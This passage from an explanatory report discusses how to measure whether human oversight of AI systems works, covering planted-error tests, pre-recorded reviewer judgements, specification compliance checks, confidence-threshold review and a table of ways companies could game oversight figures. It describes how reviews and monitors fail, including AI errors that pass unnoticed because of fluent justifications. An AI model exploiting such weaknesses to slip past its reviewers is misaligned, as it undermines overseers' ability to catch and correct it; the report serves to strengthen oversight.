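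If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The organisation can use this rate to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 24 real errors, and real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 30 in total, of which they missed about six.

Someone has to write convincing errors, keep track of them and remove them before they reach a patient or customer. The estimate also fails if the planted errors are unlike the real ones. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would detect this:

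ρ = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently.

Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the planted errors but 50% of the AI's own, perhaps because the AI's errors come with a fluent justification. Then ρ, the ratio of the second miss rate to the first, is 2.5, and the test with planted errors makes the reviewers look much better than they are. Measuring ρ requires a set of the AI's own mistakes that someone has identified by other means, and getting that set is often the hardest part.

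Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers override a system with how often it is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing. That test is too strict when errors are rare. If an AI makes one error in 1,000 outputs, a batch of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing none.

An error can also go uncorrected after it is caught. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of them, an agent or a software check detected a problem, but the error remained. Studying only failed runs understates how useful warnings are, because it excludes any run that a warning rescued. Even so, a test with planted errors should count both how many the reviewers noticed and how many remain in the final output.

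### Recording a judgement first

To learn whether reviewers agree with an AI or simply follow it, an organisation can have them write down their own answer before they see the AI's.

Suppose a reviewer judges 200 yes-or-no cases before seeing the AI's answers. The reviewer's first answers match the AI's in 160 cases and differ in 40. After seeing the AI's answers, the reviewer switches to them in 30 of those 40 cases and overrides the AI in the other ten. An ordinary log would show only a 95% approval rate. A record that includes the first answers shows that the reviewer formed independent views and gave up three-quarters of the ones that conflicted with the AI's. If seven of the ten overrides were right, the review produced a net gain of four correct answers.

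In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who made forecasts without seeing the model's differed from it by 18.7 percentiles on average. People who saw the model's forecast first, and could use it however they liked, differed by only 8.2. This helped them, because the model was usually more accurate. But it also shows that a reviewer's answer is weak evidence of their independent opinion if they saw the AI's answer first.

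Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer can nearly double their work, because they have to do the task as well as check it. Busy reviewers may enter the first answer that comes to mind. Randomly assigning what the AI recommends, as in the trial with data analysts, measures the AI's influence on people without this extra step, but few organisations could do that with real decisions.

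### Checking behaviour against the rules

Testers can write questions for each rule in a published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and measure how often the model complies. This takes little human effort if another AI grades the answers, but high compliance doesn't show that the rule influenced the model, because the model might have behaved that way without it.

A better test compares compliance before and after a rule changes. In this invented example, a developer adds two rules and leaves a third alone:

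| Rule | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| New: be polite to users | 96% | 97% |
| New: give doses in milligrams only | 20% | 85% |
| Unchanged: cite a source for medical claims | 70% | 75% |

The politeness rule has the best final score but may have had the least influence. The dosage rule probably had a large influence, since compliance with it rose by 65 points. Compliance with the unchanged rule also rose by five points, which suggests that some of the improvement came from better training in general. A developer could subtract those five points from the other rules' gains as a rough correction.

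Vague rules are harder to test, because graders may disagree about what counts as compliance. An AI grader from the same family as the model may misread a rule the same way the model does. As Ghanem points out, checking a system against its specification can't detect a harm that the specification allows, so people still have to judge whether the rules are right.

### How much review a system needs

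Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, start from the result an organisation wants and ask how much human review a system needs to reach it. The researchers, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. Verdicts above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest would go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

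c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the AI's accuracy on those cases, and h is how often the reviewers get the remaining cases right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with statistical confidence, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Both ended up above the target, partly because the researchers built in a safety margin:

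| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases reviewed | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Correct verdicts gained per 100 reviews | about 26 | about 44 |

The last row divides the gain in reliability by the share of cases reviewed. It is approximate because the accuracy figures come from one half of the cases and the reliability figures from the other. GPT-5.4 received about a third more review than Sonnet 5 but still did worse. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated when it was wrong, so more of its reviews went to cases that needed them.

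The main weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues had no one review the cases and instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They report that reviewers' accuracy could fall to 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5 before the system missed the target. Even the lower figure isn't safe to assume, since participants in the heart-sound experiment got only 58% right when every recommendation was wrong. The cases a system is least sure of may also be the hardest for people.

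Comparing systems at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on their own, and Qwen was better at ranking its own errors, yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen overshot the target because it had no usable threshold close to it. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence levels and met the target only if people reviewed every case.

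The calculation takes fairly little computing, because researchers can apply many thresholds to the same saved answers. Getting hundreds of realistic cases with known correct answers takes more work.

### Evaluating the overseers

A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, considered how organisations should evaluate human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists measures for the organisation, such as cost and documentation, and for the overseers, such as knowledge, motivation and mental workload. It also suggests measuring how well the support tools detect problems, how quickly people resolve them, and how the AI system performs with and without oversight.

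Only a comparison of results with and without oversight measures its influence on them directly. The other methods can help explain the findings. For example, if oversight makes no difference, a test of the overseers' knowledge may show whether training would help.

Withholding review from real patients to measure its effect would be hard to justify. A hospital can instead review every case as usual, save the AI's original output beside the reviewer's final version, and have an independent expert grade a random sample of both. The expert's time is expensive, and the comparison misses indirect effects, such as staff using the AI more carelessly because they know someone will check.

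In a framework developed from the same seminar, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this, which seem to call for different tests. *Handover* means that people take over when the AI fails, which an organisation can test with a drill. *Error detection* means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them, which planted errors test well. *Synergy* means that people and AI together do better than either alone, so testing it requires results from people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

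Checking more outputs doesn't guarantee any of these. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave domain experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A report could truthfully have called such a review complete.

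### Effort figures and how to check them

The table pairs common measures of effort with measures of influence that a company could publish beside them. A company could manipulate any of the measures of influence too.

| Effort figure | Influence figure to publish with it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of human labels | Change in behaviour when the developer retrains without them | Compare with an unusually weak model, or report only the tests that improved |
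| Spending on expert annotators | Change when cheaper or AI labels replace theirs | Choose poor replacements |
| Hours of red-teaming | Share of reported faults that stay fixed on retesting | Count many versions of one easy fault |
| Share of outputs reviewed | Error rates before and after review | Leave difficult cases out of the sample |
| Average time per review | Share of planted errors that reviewers remove | Plant obvious errors, or warn the reviewers |
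| Number of overrides | Errors fixed minus correct outputs spoilt | Let the reviewers decide which overrides were right |
| Human approval of every decision | How often a reviewer's first answer prevails when the AI disagrees | Reward reviewers for refusing to change their minds |
| Number of people consulted | Change in behaviour under the rules they altered | Credit them with changes the company had already planned |

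Most of these tricks depend on the company choosing the test after it knows what will look good. An outsider can prevent that by writing the planted errors or picking the sample, and by having the company commit to a method in advance.

Figures can be too favourable even when no one intends to cheat. Chatrath and colleagues chose confidence thresholds on one half of the cases and tested them on the other. Of the thresholds that only just met a target on the first half, 46% met it on the second. With a five-point safety margin, 95% did.
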